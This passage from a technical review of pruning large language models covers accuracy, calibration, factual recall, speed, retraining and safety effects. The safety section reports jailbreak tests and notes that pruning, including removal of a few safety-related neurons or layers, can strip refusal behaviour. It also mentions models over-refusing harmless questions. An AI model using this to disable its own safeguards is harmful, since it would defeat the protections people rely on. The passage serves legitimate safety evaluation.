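| Qwen3-32B | 71.7 | 72.6 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 71.0 | 46.0 | 49.1 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 93.0 | 85.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 |

The 32B row looks unreliable. Before pruning, the 32B model scores below the 4B model. After pruning, the SparseGPT version solves 0.8 per cent of problems and the Wanda version 72.6 per cent, although the SparseGPT version has the better perplexity (7.91 against 8.69). In the other rows, the share of accuracy that remains after pruning with Wanda rises from 12 per cent at 0.6 billion weights to 88 per cent at 14 billion.

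As with the neuron cuts in Qwen3.5, a smaller dense model does better than a larger pruned one. A half-sparse Qwen3-8B has about as many non-zero weights as a dense Qwen3-4B, but it scores 63 and the dense model scores 84.5. Even the half-sparse 14B model scores lower than the dense 4B one. The comparison was closer on older models and easier questions. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) pruned Vicuna-13B, a chatbot built on the first LLaMA, to the size of Vicuna-7B. On MMLU, SparseGPT's version scored 46.3 per cent, about the same as the dense 7B model's 46.7. Wanda's version scored 45.3 and the magnitude-pruned one 31.7.

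### What better calibration recovers

Part of the loss comes from choosing the weights with the wrong text. Von Rad and colleagues replaced C4 with equal numbers of training examples from GSM8K, MATH and the science test ARC-Challenge, and ran SparseGPT again at 50 per cent:

| | LLaMA, C4 | LLaMA, reasoning text | Qwen, C4 | Qwen, reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.9 | 55.0 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
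| MATH-500 | 8.4 | 12.0 | 43.2 | 59.0 |
| MMLU | 48.3 | 56.9 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| HellaSwag | 71.7 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 71.1 |

LLaMA's GSM8K score rises by half, and the only loss is four points on Qwen's HellaSwag score. But the calibration text comes from the same collections as the test questions, so the gain on unrelated reasoning could be smaller. Even the biggest improvement leaves LLaMA 22 points below its dense score.

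An easy test may not show the benefit of better calibration text. In *Think Before You Prune* (2025), a reasoning model pruned using ordinary pre-training text for calibration still scored 89.4 per cent on GSM8K, a drop of 3.3 per cent. Calibrating on worked mathematics instead improved accuracy by 7 to 8 per cent on three harder collections, MATH-500, AIME and OlympiadBench. Text that the model had written itself worked best on nearly every test, including science questions, where the mathematics text transferred badly.

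### Recognising a fact and recalling it

UNICOMP's knowledge tests all offer the right answer among the options. The picture changes when a model has to produce the fact itself. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with two sets of short factual questions. PopQA has about 14,000 questions on people, places and works, and Head-to-Tail has about 18,000. They counted how many of the questions that the dense model answered correctly were wrong after compression. For Llama under Wanda:

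| Zeros | Perplexity | Loss added | Correct PopQA answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.1 | – | – |
| 30% anywhere | 9.3 | 0.27 | 22.6% |
| 50% anywhere | 12.7 | 0.58 | 54.7% |
| 50%, 4:8 pattern | 18.0 | 0.93 | 64.7% |
| 50%, 2:4 pattern | 30.7 | 1.46 | 71.5% |
| 70% anywhere | 237 | 3.50 | 98.7% |

At 50 per cent sparsity, the model loses more than half of its correct answers, although UNICOMP reports that it retains 84 per cent of its knowledge. The knowledge bias therefore seems to be largely an effect of test format, because a half-sparse model can often still recognise a fact that it can no longer retrieve.

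The loss rates overstate the damage from pruning for two reasons. Wu and colleagues calibrated on only 32 passages of 512 tokens, about a sixteenth of the usual amount, which probably hurt SparseGPT more than Wanda. The rates leave out questions that only the compressed model answers correctly, so they include ordinary variation in answers. Storing the weights in four bits with GPTQ also loses 22.3 per cent of the correct PopQA answers.

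Wu and colleagues sorted the questions by how popular the subject is and found that pruned models keep a larger share of their accuracy on obscure subjects than on popular ones, contrary to what they expected. This held in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting on PopQA, and in 82 of 105 on Head-to-Tail. Pruned models are still most accurate on popular subjects. One possible reason for the smaller relative loss on obscure subjects, which they didn't test, is that some answers are easy to guess from the question alone. A model may guess an obscure politician's occupation correctly without having stored it, so the answer doesn't depend on a fact that pruning could erase.

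The compressed models don't become suitably unsure about what they have forgotten, so users can't rely on a model's confidence to spot the gaps. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its own answer, rescaled so that, on a held-out sample, a confidence of 0.5 meant being right half the time. After Wanda removed 30 per cent of the weights, Llama's median confidence in its newly wrong answers was 0.51 for obscure subjects and 0.59 for popular ones, which is high for a model that gets only about a quarter of PopQA right. Confidence fell close to zero only at 70 per cent, when almost no correct answers remained.

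### Harder tasks fail at lower ratios

Jaiswal and colleagues had found much of this in 2023. Their collection of tests, LLM-KICK, measures how far Vicuna can be pruned while losing no more than 5 per cent of the dense model's performance:

| Task | Highest sparsity within the 5 per cent tolerance |
|---|---|
| Answering from documents in the prompt | about 40% (7B), 50% (13B) |
| MMLU | about 20–40% |
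| Open-ended instructions, judged by GPT-4 | about 25% |
| Recalling facts, no documents | 20–25% |

Over the same range, perplexity did not change significantly until the pruning ratio reached 45 to 60 per cent. In nearly every setting, no model with a regular pattern of zeros stayed within the tolerance. These limits depend on the chosen tolerance, so the order in which the tasks fail is more informative. When the prompt contained the needed document, the pruned models mostly had to find and copy the answer, which they could still do at ratios where they could no longer recall the same kind of fact. They also summarised news stories well, but did worse as the stories got longer.

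Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, varied the difficulty of the same task. They gave Vicuna-7B two, three or four answer options on MMLU, and between zero and five solved examples. They also varied how much text surrounded the answer in a document. Each time, removing the smallest weights reduced accuracy more on the harder version. With five solved examples, the model could lose about 14 per cent of its weights without any drop in accuracy, but with none, the same cut lowered accuracy.

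Part of the trend may come from how Yin and colleagues measure damage, which is as a share of the dense model's score. Suppose the dense model scores 70 per cent with two options and 47 per cent with four. If pruning reduces it to guessing, it loses 29 per cent of its score with two options and 47 per cent with four, so it looks more fragile on the four-option version even though it is guessing on both.

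Another of their comparisons doesn't have this problem. It ranks tests by how far Vicuna-13B falls short of people, which makes PIQA easy, HellaSwag medium and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, hard. Vicuna-13B gets only 36.4 per cent on OpenBookQA, so dropping to the level of guessing would lower its score by at most 31 per cent, less than on either of the other tests. Yin and colleagues still report that scores fall more on harder tests, even though the OpenBookQA score has the least room to fall.

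They also claim that the damage is irreversible. When they let the deleted weights grow back during fine-tuning, accuracy on the harder tasks stayed below that of an unpruned model. Those experiments used RoBERTa, a small text classifier from 2019, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to long retraining.

### Two points don't make a curve

UNICOMP's main comparison reports scores only for the dense models and at 50 per cent pruning. It therefore can't show whether LLaMA's GSM8K score fell steadily or held level until a sharp drop at, say, 45 per cent. Qwen's small loss on GSM8K at 50 per cent also doesn't show whether pruning another five percentage points would be harmless.

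Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, filled in the middle of the range for reasoning models. They pruned Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with SparseGPT and scored them on MATH-500. They calibrated on C4 and, separately, on mathematics problems together with the reasoning that the dense model had written for them:

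| Sparsity | 1.5B, C4 | 1.5B, own reasoning | 7B, C4 | 7B, own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.2 | 83.2 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| 20% | 82.2 | 83.2 | 90.2 | 93.4 |
| 30% | 76.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 93.4 |
| 40% | 65.8 | 77.4 | 89.0 | 91.2 |
| 50% | 35.6 | 66.4 | 74.4 | 90.0 |

When calibrated on C4, the 7B model loses 4.6 points by 40 per cent pruning and another 14.6 between 40 and 50 per cent. The 1.5B model is already declining at 30 per cent. When the 7B model is calibrated on its own reasoning, it shows no sharp drop up to 50 per cent. Testing only at 50 per cent would therefore make the same model look badly damaged or nearly intact, depending on the calibration text.

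Lucas and colleagues attribute the gain to the text the model processes as it works. A chatbot mostly processes its prompt, but a reasoning model processes thousands of tokens of its own text, and web pages hardly activate the computation that produces those tokens. In *OBC-Prune*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) also give more weight to the sentences that mattered most in successful solutions and less to those that mattered most in failed ones. They report better accuracy than earlier calibration methods in most settings at 40 and 50 per cent pruning.

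### Reliability scores

UNICOMP also tests models on 30 datasets from TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthy behaviour, and scores them against the dense model in the same way. The table gives the results for Wanda. Its last column gives the rank correlation between each reliability score and retained performance across 17 combinations of model and compression method, including quantisation and distillation.

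| | LLaMA, 50% | LLaMA, 2:4 | Qwen, 50% | Qwen, 2:4 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 88.7 | 55.7 | 93.6 | 87.2 | 0.73 |
| Robustness | 84.3 | 73.4 | 96.6 | 97.4 | 0.86 |
| Ethics | 89.1 | 72.0 | 98.0 | 92.3 | 0.90 |
| Safety | 100.7 | 95.7 | 76.7 | 89.3 | −0.04 |
| Privacy | 94.7 | 86.9 | 107.9 | 105.6 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 85.0 | 93.5 | 58.2 | 75.1 | 0.36 |

"Robustness" here means how well a model handles altered wording, adversarially edited sentences, and unfamiliar material such as product reviews and medical cases. LLaMA's drop comes mostly from two unfamiliar tasks. Its score falls from 68.5 to 48.1 on choosing when to use a tool, and from 79.5 to 46.2 on medical diagnosis. Its score on reworded instructions doesn't change. Several of these tests measure accuracy on unusual questions, so a strong correlation with general performance is unsurprising. Much of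 the truthfulness score also comes from question answering.

Von Rad and colleagues conclude that retained performance doesn't reliably predict safety, fairness or privacy. Their advice to test these directly is sound, but 17 data points are too few to show that there is no correlation. In a sample that small, a true correlation of 0.6 could easily be measured as 0.36.

The safety score averages resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), refusal of plainly harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless requests that only sound dangerous, so it can hide a drop in any one of them. LLaMA with 2:4 zeros scores 95.7 overall, although its refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.0 to 59.5 per cent. The jailbreak component is also doubtful, since the automatic judge agreed with human annotators on only 8 of the 13 jailbreak responses they checked. Three compressed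 versions of Qwen have the same jailbreak score, 35.00, and the dense LLaMA and dense Qwen both have 86.97. Identical values to two decimals on 1,300 prompts look more like a processing error than a coincidence.

Averages also hide changes in social bias. Wu and colleagues measured how often a model prefers a stereotyped reading of sentences about occupations. In Llama pruned by SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern, this preference fell by 2.2 percentage points overall but by 53 points for sentences about secretaries. The 53-point fall is the largest of many and its 95 per cent interval runs from 14 to 78 points, so its exact size is unreliable, but even the low end is several times the overall fall.

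### Speed and memory

Pruning is worth some lost accuracy only if it saves something. Von Rad and colleagues timed LLaMA-3.1-8B on an Nvidia H100 with vLLM, a common program for serving models. The last two rows show Minitron, a model that Nvidia cut in half, by width or by depth, and then retrained at length.

| Version | Tokens per second | Relative to dense | Graphics memory (GB) | File size (GB) | GSM8K |
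|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 41,498 | 1.00 | 20.4 | 15.0 | 76.8 |
| Wanda, 50% | 42,337 | 1.02 | 20.4 | 15.0 | 19.5 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 42,440 | 1.02 | 20.4 | 15.0 | 36.9 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 71,194 | 1.72 | 20.4 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 72,531 | 1.75 | 20.4 | 15.0 | 9.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 38,150 | 0.92 | 10.5 | 5.4 | 73.3 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 55,109 | 1.33 | 20.3 | 8.5 | 73.1 |
| Minitron, width | 68,595 | 1.65 | 13.7 | 8.5 | 51.6 |
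| Minitron, depth | 78,606 | 1.89 | 13.7 | 8.5 | 30.0 |

Unstructured pruning saves no time or memory here because the program stores the zeros too. The 2:4 pattern makes the model about 1.7 times faster, close to the theoretical maximum of two that *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives for this hardware, but LLaMA loses nearly all of its arithmetic ability. Of the smaller distilled models, only the one with fewer layers is faster than the 2:4 versions. Four-bit storage halves memory use and keeps 95 per cent of the GSM8K score, which is hard for any pruning method in the table to match.

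The timing test uses prompts of 1,024 tokens and replies of 16, so it mostly measures how fast the model processes the prompt. When the model generates long replies, the processor spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, so storing fewer weights should help, by an amount that depends on the storage format. At 50 per cent sparsity, storing a 16-bit position with each remaining 16-bit weight takes the same space as the dense matrix. Using one bit to mark whether each original weight was kept takes an average of 9 bits per original weight, compared with 16 in the dense matrix. The processor could then fetch the weights at most 1.8 times as fast, not counting the time to unpack them.

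This explains why general-purpose software for sparse matrices often gives no meaningful speed-up between 30 and 60 per cent sparsity, the range where language models still work (Kim, Lee and Do, 2026, *Unified Static–Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference*). Kim, Lee and Do's own system, which also skips small activations while the model runs, is on average 1.24 to 1.37 times as fast as earlier specialised systems. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a routine for 50 per cent sparsity that is on average 3.9 times as fast as Sputnik, an older sparse routine. Both comparisons are with other sparse software, so neither figure measures how much faster a pruned model is than the dense one.

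CPUs handle scattered zeros better than GPUs do. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) measured a speed-up of about four times for LLaMA-2-7B on a CPU at 90 per cent sparsity. Without retraining, though, one-shot pruning ruins that model well before 90 per cent.

Pruned reasoning models generate more tokens, which can cancel out a gain in tokens per second. Lucas and colleagues found that the dense 7B model took 23 minutes to finish MATH-500. After SparseGPT removed half its weights using C4 calibration, it took 135 minutes. The 1.5B model went from 23 minutes to 157. Calibrating the 7B model on its own reasoning instead reduced its time to 35 minutes, still about 50 per cent longer than the dense model took.

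## Safety and resistance to attack as the pruning ratio rises

Early work on pruning and attacks often used image classifiers. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, pruned networks that sort small pictures into ten classes. They measured accuracy on ordinary pictures and on pictures that an attacker had altered slightly to cause mistakes. One network had trained on such altered pictures, which makes a network harder to fool. With no retraining after pruning, its accuracy fell by 5 per cent of its original value at these pruning ratios:

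| | Single weights | Whole filters and neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 59% | 34% |
| Attacked pictures | 49% | 28% |

Accuracy on attacked images fell by 5 per cent at a slightly lower pruning ratio than accuracy on ordinary images, though the measure may explain part of the gap. The 5 per cent is relative to the original score, and a network usually classifies fewer attacked images correctly, so a smaller loss in percentage points is enough to reach the threshold. For example, if a network classified 80 per cent of ordinary images and 50 per cent of attacked ones correctly, the thresholds would be losses of 4 and 2.5 points, and a three-point loss on both would exceed only the second.

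A second network showed no gap. It was trained so that software can prove, for some pictures, that no small change to the picture will alter the network's answer. Ordinary accuracy and proven accuracy both fell by 5 per cent at a pruning ratio of 49 per cent, whether single weights or whole filters were removed. Retraining did more harm than moderate pruning. Five rounds of training on ordinary pictures, without pruning, cut proven accuracy from 51 to 6.5 per cent.

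Later research is divided on whether sparsity helps against attacks. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites some papers in which it helps and others in which the result depends on the amount and type of sparsity and on the attack.

For language models, the closest equivalent is a question reworded or written to trip the model up. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that pruned models struggle on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, while quantised models do about as well as the originals. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) reports that its method of choosing which layers to remove preserves accuracy on ANLI, a set of adversarially written questions, better than other methods. UNICOMP reports its robustness score only for models pruned by 50 per cent. These results don't show whether accuracy on difficult input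 breaks down at a lower pruning ratio than accuracy on ordinary input. There is better evidence of how refusals, toxicity, stereotypes and invented facts change as the ratio rises.

### Refusing harmful requests

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found in *Pruning for Protection* that light pruning can make a chatbot safer. They used Wanda to prune only the attention matrices of three 7-billion-weight models, to 10, 20 and 30 per cent sparsity, then tested the models on 225 harmful tasks, each placed in ten jailbreak prompts. The attention matrices hold about a third of LLaMA-2-7B's weights, so pruning them to 20 per cent sparsity removes about 6 per cent of the model.

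LLaMA-2 Chat refused harmful requests more often as sparsity rose to 20 per cent, with an average gain of 8.5 per cent across five kinds of harm. At 30 per cent sparsity, it refused them less often than the unpruned model did. Vicuna improved moderately, while Mistral-7B-Instruct, which refused least often to begin with, hardly changed. Only LLaMA-2 Chat had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of safety training.

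Hasan and colleagues counted a reply as safe only if the model refused, so garbled text doesn't explain the safety gain at 20 per cent sparsity. Other abilities barely changed, with accuracy falling from 48.3 to 47.5 per cent on MMLU and from 19.7 to 18.2 per cent on GSM8K. Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning makes the model more sensitive to unnatural language, such as the wording of a jailbreak prompt, and less distracted by it. They found that the model at 20 per cent sparsity gave jailbreak prompts a higher perplexity than the dense model did, even when both gave the task alone the same perplexity. The tokens of the harmful task also attended more to one another and less to the surrounding pretext, and this effect peaked at 20 per cent sparsity.

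But the same would happen if the pruned model had become worse at following elaborate instructions, since a jailbreak prompt largely consists of them. Putting harmless tasks in the same ten prompts would distinguish the two explanations. The paper's benchmarks can't distinguish them because they cover knowledge, arithmetic, common sense and finding facts in a document.

The improvement is also hard to see on other attacks. On a published set of harmful requests called AdvBench, placed in the same prompts, LLaMA-2 Chat failed to refuse 21 of 5,720 requests when dense, and 16, 14 and 25 at 10, 20 and 30 per cent sparsity. Differences that small could easily be chance. Hasan and colleagues also ran an automated attack on ten requests at each ratio:

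| Sparsity (attention only) | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks out of 10 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The result at 30 per cent pruning is reported as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.09, without correcting for the four ratios tested. The attack also works as well at 40 per cent pruning as on the dense model.

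Pruning meant to change a model's behaviour can affect how often it refuses much more than pruning meant to shrink it. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that refusals on one set of harmful prompts rose from 55.7 to 93.2 per cent after pruning meant to discourage unsafe replies. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), removing weights involved in harmful replies increased refusals in safety-trained models and reduced them in models without such training. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) point out in *Addition by Subtraction* that safety behaviour can depend on a small number of neurons, so a model may lose it at a very low pruning ratio if those neurons are pruned.

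### Where refusals decline

Higher pruning ratios and structured pruning mostly weaken refusals. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested LLaMA-2-7B Chat before and after pruning it to 50 per cent sparsity. The model failed to refuse 16 per cent of plainly harmful requests before pruning, 17 per cent after Wanda and 60 per cent after magnitude pruning. With attack text added to the requests, the failure rate was 9 per cent before pruning. After Wanda, it was 24 per cent when the calibration data were ordinary instructions and 13 per cent when they were harmful requests and refusals.

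Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, varied the ratio of structured pruning. They tested a method that picks, for each batch of prompts, which channels (neurons and slices of attention heads) to skip. They treated the dense model's decisions to refuse or answer as correct:

| Model | Channels removed | Agreement with the dense model | Wrongly accepted requests |
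|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B Chat | 15% | 70.2% | 29.0% |
| | 30% | 62.4% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 15% | 89.1% | 5.8% |
| | 30% | 82.0% | 16.9% |

Pruning LLaMA-2 by 15 per cent does nearly all the damage to its refusals, and going to 30 per cent adds little, so the damage does not speed up past a threshold. In Qwen2.5, wrong acceptances rise faster between 15 and 30 per cent than in the first 15. Two pruning steps and two models are too few to establish a common curve. At 30 per cent pruning, protecting the channels most active on harmful prompts lowered the rate of wrong acceptances to 25.4 per cent for LLaMA-2 and 9.2 per cent for Qwen2.5.

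Removing whole layers has a larger effect on small models. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, deleted between 12.5 and 25 per cent of the layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The models refused between 66 and 97 per cent of 100 unsafe prompts before the cut and between 29 and 51 per cent after it. Their scores on arithmetic and on calling software tools fell proportionally further, to at most 7 per cent of the original.

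It's unclear how much of this drop is a loss of safety. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it had one of a set of phrases near its start, and incoherent text contains none of them. A model that produces incoherent text therefore looks unsafe on this measure, even if its replies wouldn't help anyone do harm.

Dhoka and colleagues also asked 100 harmless questions to test whether a model can tell them from unsafe ones. Dense Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97 per cent of unsafe prompts, but also 51 per cent of harmless ones. After layer removal and a short retraining that included no safety examples, it refused 50 per cent of unsafe prompts and 6 per cent of harmless ones. The gap between the two rates hardly changed, from 46 points to 44. By that measure the shortened model distinguishes unsafe from harmless prompts about as well as before, but it answers many more of both. The change would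 look like a collapse in safety if a study counted only unsafe prompts, or an improvement if it counted only harmless ones.

### Toxicity scores and broken text

Broken text lowers toxicity scores. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used four methods to prune LLaMA-2 and its instruction-tuned relative Tülu-2 to between 10 and 60 per cent sparsity. They gave the models prompts likely to draw out offensive text and used classifiers to score the continuations. The models seemed to become more respectful as perplexity rose. Under heavy magnitude pruning, toxicity scores fell almost to zero because the output was no longer language and the classifiers found nothing offensive in it.

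Patel and colleagues found that the toxicity score of LLaMA-2-7B Chat rose from roughly 0.0075 in the dense model to a peak of 0.044 with 20 per cent of the channels removed, then fell as more were removed. They suggest that the fall may reflect worse language instead of safer behaviour. If so, a model with 30 per cent of its channels removed could have the same toxicity score as one with 10 per cent removed, but for a different reason.

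A low attack success rate can be misleading if pruning has stopped the model from producing valid text. *Mask2Shield* (2026) describes a model trained to withstand the loss of safety-related neurons. Its developers removed the neurons that scored highest for safety and tested the model on 313 harmful requests. With 5 per cent removed, 18 attacks succeeded, but only 68 per cent of the replies were valid text. With 10 per cent removed, none of the replies were valid, so a low attack success rate at that ratio is not evidence of safety.

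### Stereotypes

The clearest turning points come from Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*. They used questions from BBQ, the test of social bias in UNICOMP, whose text gives too little information to answer. Each offers a stereotyped answer, another answer and "unknown", which is the correct one. A model that guesses picks the stereotype a third of the time. The table gives the share of stereotyped answers under Wanda, and the loss that pruning adds on a separate sample of text:

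| Model | Dense | 50% sparsity | 70% sparsity | Loss added, 50% | Loss added, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 0.38 | 2.02 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 0.24 | 1.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 0.03 | 0.49 |

Gemma and Phi are stable up to 50 per cent sparsity and then change abruptly. Mistral changes earlier. Among questions on which the dense model never chose the stereotype, the pruned model chose it at least once in five tries on 6.7 per cent at 30 per cent sparsity and on 41 per cent at 50 per cent sparsity.

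At 70 per cent pruning, most of the change comes from lost ability. Gemma chose the stereotype 33.2 per cent of the time and "unknown" 33.7 per cent of the time, about what guessing among three answers would produce. Guessing does not show a preference for the stereotype, although Rath and Maliakkal report this result as a 411 per cent increase in bias.

Mistral at 50 per cent is different. Its 51.9 per cent is far too high for guessing, and its loss has risen by only 0.03, so the model is still fluent. It seems to have become less likely to say that the text doesn't contain the answer. Perplexity doesn't reveal this change and would even rank the models in the wrong order, since Gemma's loss rises much more at 50 per cent while its stereotyped answers don't change.

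Rath and Maliakkal conclude that Wanda is the more dangerous method because it keeps a model fluent while making it less cautious. They suggest that calibrating on web text favours weights needed for fluent writing over those needed for withholding judgement, but they didn't test this. Their conclusion depends heavily on the results for Mistral. At 50 per cent sparsity, but in Phi, magnitude pruning led the model to choose the stereotype about 34 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as Wanda did.

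Xu and colleagues found that bias on BBQ rose with sparsity in LLaMA-2-13B and Tülu-2-13B while accuracy fell sharply. Bias against a single group sometimes changed more than the overall score between one ten-point step in sparsity and the next, with no clear pattern. The dialect results were more consistent, with the models predicting African American English worse than standard English at every pruning ratio. Pruning did not narrow this gap. Even with half its weights removed, LLaMA-2-13B predicted standard English better than the dense model predicted African American English.

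### Invented details in summaries

Pruning can also reduce hallucination, at least when the model works from a supplied document. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had five models summarise news stories, contracts and medical abstracts. Hallucination risk, measured automatically by whether each summary follows from its source, fell steadily as sparsity rose from 10 to 50 per cent. By one measure, LLaMA-2-13B pruned with Wanda had 0.98 times the dense model's risk at 10 per cent sparsity, 0.90 times at 30 and 0.73 times at 50.

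Human raters then compared summaries of 100 news articles by dense models and by versions that SparseGPT had pruned in the 2:4 pattern. The table counts the articles on which they picked each model's summary as the answer:

| Which summary… | LLaMA-2-7B, dense | LLaMA-2-7B, pruned | Mistral-7B, dense | Mistral-7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has more hallucinations? | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| leaves out more key information? | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
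| repeats itself more? | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| matches the source better? | 28 | 21 | 31 | 23 |

The pruned LLaMA-2 hallucinates less, but it omits more and repeats itself more, and the raters judged its summaries a worse match overall. For Mistral, the difference in hallucinations is too small to be meaningful.

Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that hallucination risk falls because pruning removes stored knowledge, which makes the model rely more on the source document. Pruned models do share more wording with the document at 50 per cent sparsity, which fits this explanation. In the LLaMA-2 models, however, shared wording fell until 30 per cent sparsity and only then rose, while hallucination risk was already falling, so copying can't be the whole explanation. The researchers didn't test ratios above 50 per cent because the models' language breaks down soon afterwards, so hallucination risk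 may start to rise at a ratio they didn't test.

The gain doesn't carry over to questions without a source document. Xu and colleagues tested Tülu-2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The dense model scored 57.7 per cent. At 50 per cent sparsity, it scored 57.5 with SparseGPT, 41.9 with Wanda and 30.5 with magnitude pruning. Wanda scored higher, at 48.8, under the stricter 4:8 pattern, which suggests that the scores are noisy. Most of the drops are still too large to ignore, and they agree with the loss of factual recall that Wu and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B.

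## Retraining pruned models and how far it moves the point of collapse

SparseGPT leaves LLaMA-2-7B with a perplexity of 1,369 after removing 90 per cent of its weights. Interleaving the pruning with about 100 minutes of training on one graphics processor lowers it to 21. Most of the curves so far come from models that had no training after pruning, or only a short tuning, such as the LoRA runs on Qwen2.5 and the fine-tuned versions of LLM-Pruner and SliceGPT. Those curves can't show how much of a collapse comes from removing weights and how much from not adjusting the ones that remain.

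### Why the surviving weights can fill in

Some of the damage is repairable without any training, because neurons overlap in what they compute. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruct the Pruned Model without Any Retraining*, predict each deleted neuron $k$ from the neurons that remain:

$$x_k \approx c + \sum_{l\ \text{kept}} m_l\,x_l$$

Least squares on a calibration sample gives $c$ and $m_l$. For example, if neuron 3 always equals twice neuron 1 plus one, pruning can remove neuron 3 and keep the output exactly the same by adding twice its column of output weights to neuron 1's column and once to the bias. FLAP's repair is the special case in which every $m_l$ is zero.

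Wang and colleagues tested this mainly on BERT, a text classifier from 2018 with about 100 million weights. After one pruning rule removed half of the weights, the average score on eight tests fell from 87.5 to 57.0, and the repair raised it to 78.4.

Training can recover more of the lost quality, since it lets several matrices compensate for one another. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) retrain one transformer layer at a time to match the dense model's outputs. With half the weights of LLaMA-3-8B zeroed by Wanda, this lowered perplexity from 9.14 to 7.68 in 1.4 hours. A version of LoRA that preserves the zeros reached 7.70, but needed 19 hours and 64 times as much text. Repairing each matrix separately almost always worked less well, because small errors in the matrices add up.

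### Cutting once or cutting in stages

Retraining after a single cut can only adjust the weights that the pruning method kept. Gradual pruning removes some weights, trains the rest, scores them again and removes more. Each cut is small enough for training to repair most of the damage, and the new scores reflect how the remaining weights have changed to compensate for the deleted ones.

Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, built a method called ETAPS on this idea. At stage $i$, the model uses the weights

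$$w_i = M_i \odot (\theta + \delta_i)$$

where $\theta$ holds the original weights, which never change, $M_i$ is the mask of ones and zeros, and $\delta_i$ is a small trainable correction. Each stage has three steps:

1. ETAPS scores every surviving weight by its size times its average absolute gradient, ranks the whole model in one list and deletes the lowest scorers for good.
2. It trains the correction on web text. In LLaMA-2-7B, the correction can alter only 80 million weights, or 1.2 per cent of those open to pruning.
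3. The gradients from that training supply the scores for the next cut.

The sparsity follows a curve that starts steeply:

$$S_i = S_{\max}\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{i}{P}\right)^3\right)$$

With $P = 32$ stages and a target of removing 90 per cent of the weights, the first eight stages remove 52 per cent and the last 16 remove only 11 per cent. Training gets longer as the cuts get smaller, from 8 steps after the first cut to 248 after the last. A full run uses 67 million tokens, about one thirty-thousandth of LLaMA-2's training data.

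The main competitor is ELSA, which *The Unseen Frontier* (2025) introduced. It trains the weights and chooses the mask together, using ADMM to push the whole model towards the target sparsity. This takes a lot of memory because ELSA stores extra variables for every weight.

### Six models from 50 to 90 per cent

Randrianantenaina and colleagues compared the two methods on six models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text:

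| Model | Dense | ETAPS, 50% | ETAPS, 70% | ETAPS, 90% | ELSA, 90% | SparseGPT, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.6 | 30.8 | 42.9 | 79.8 | 95.9 | 6,987 |
| OPT-1.3B | 14.6 | 14.8 | 20.3 | 54.6 | 61.0 | 6,416 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.7 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 34.7 | 41.9 | 6,907 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.8 | 10.1 | 17.1 | 36.0 | 49.6 | 1,498 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.5 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 21.0 | 28.0 | 1,369 |
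| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.9 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 30.2 | 1,294 |

ETAPS had lower perplexity than ELSA on every model at every ratio tested. The widest gap, on LLaMA-2-13B, is the least certain, because the ELSA figures for that model come from ELSA's own paper rather than a run under the same conditions. Model size makes little difference at a pruning ratio of 90 per cent, where ETAPS adds 1.34 to the loss of LLaMA-2-7B, 1.28 to that of the 13B model and 1.26 to that of the 70B model.

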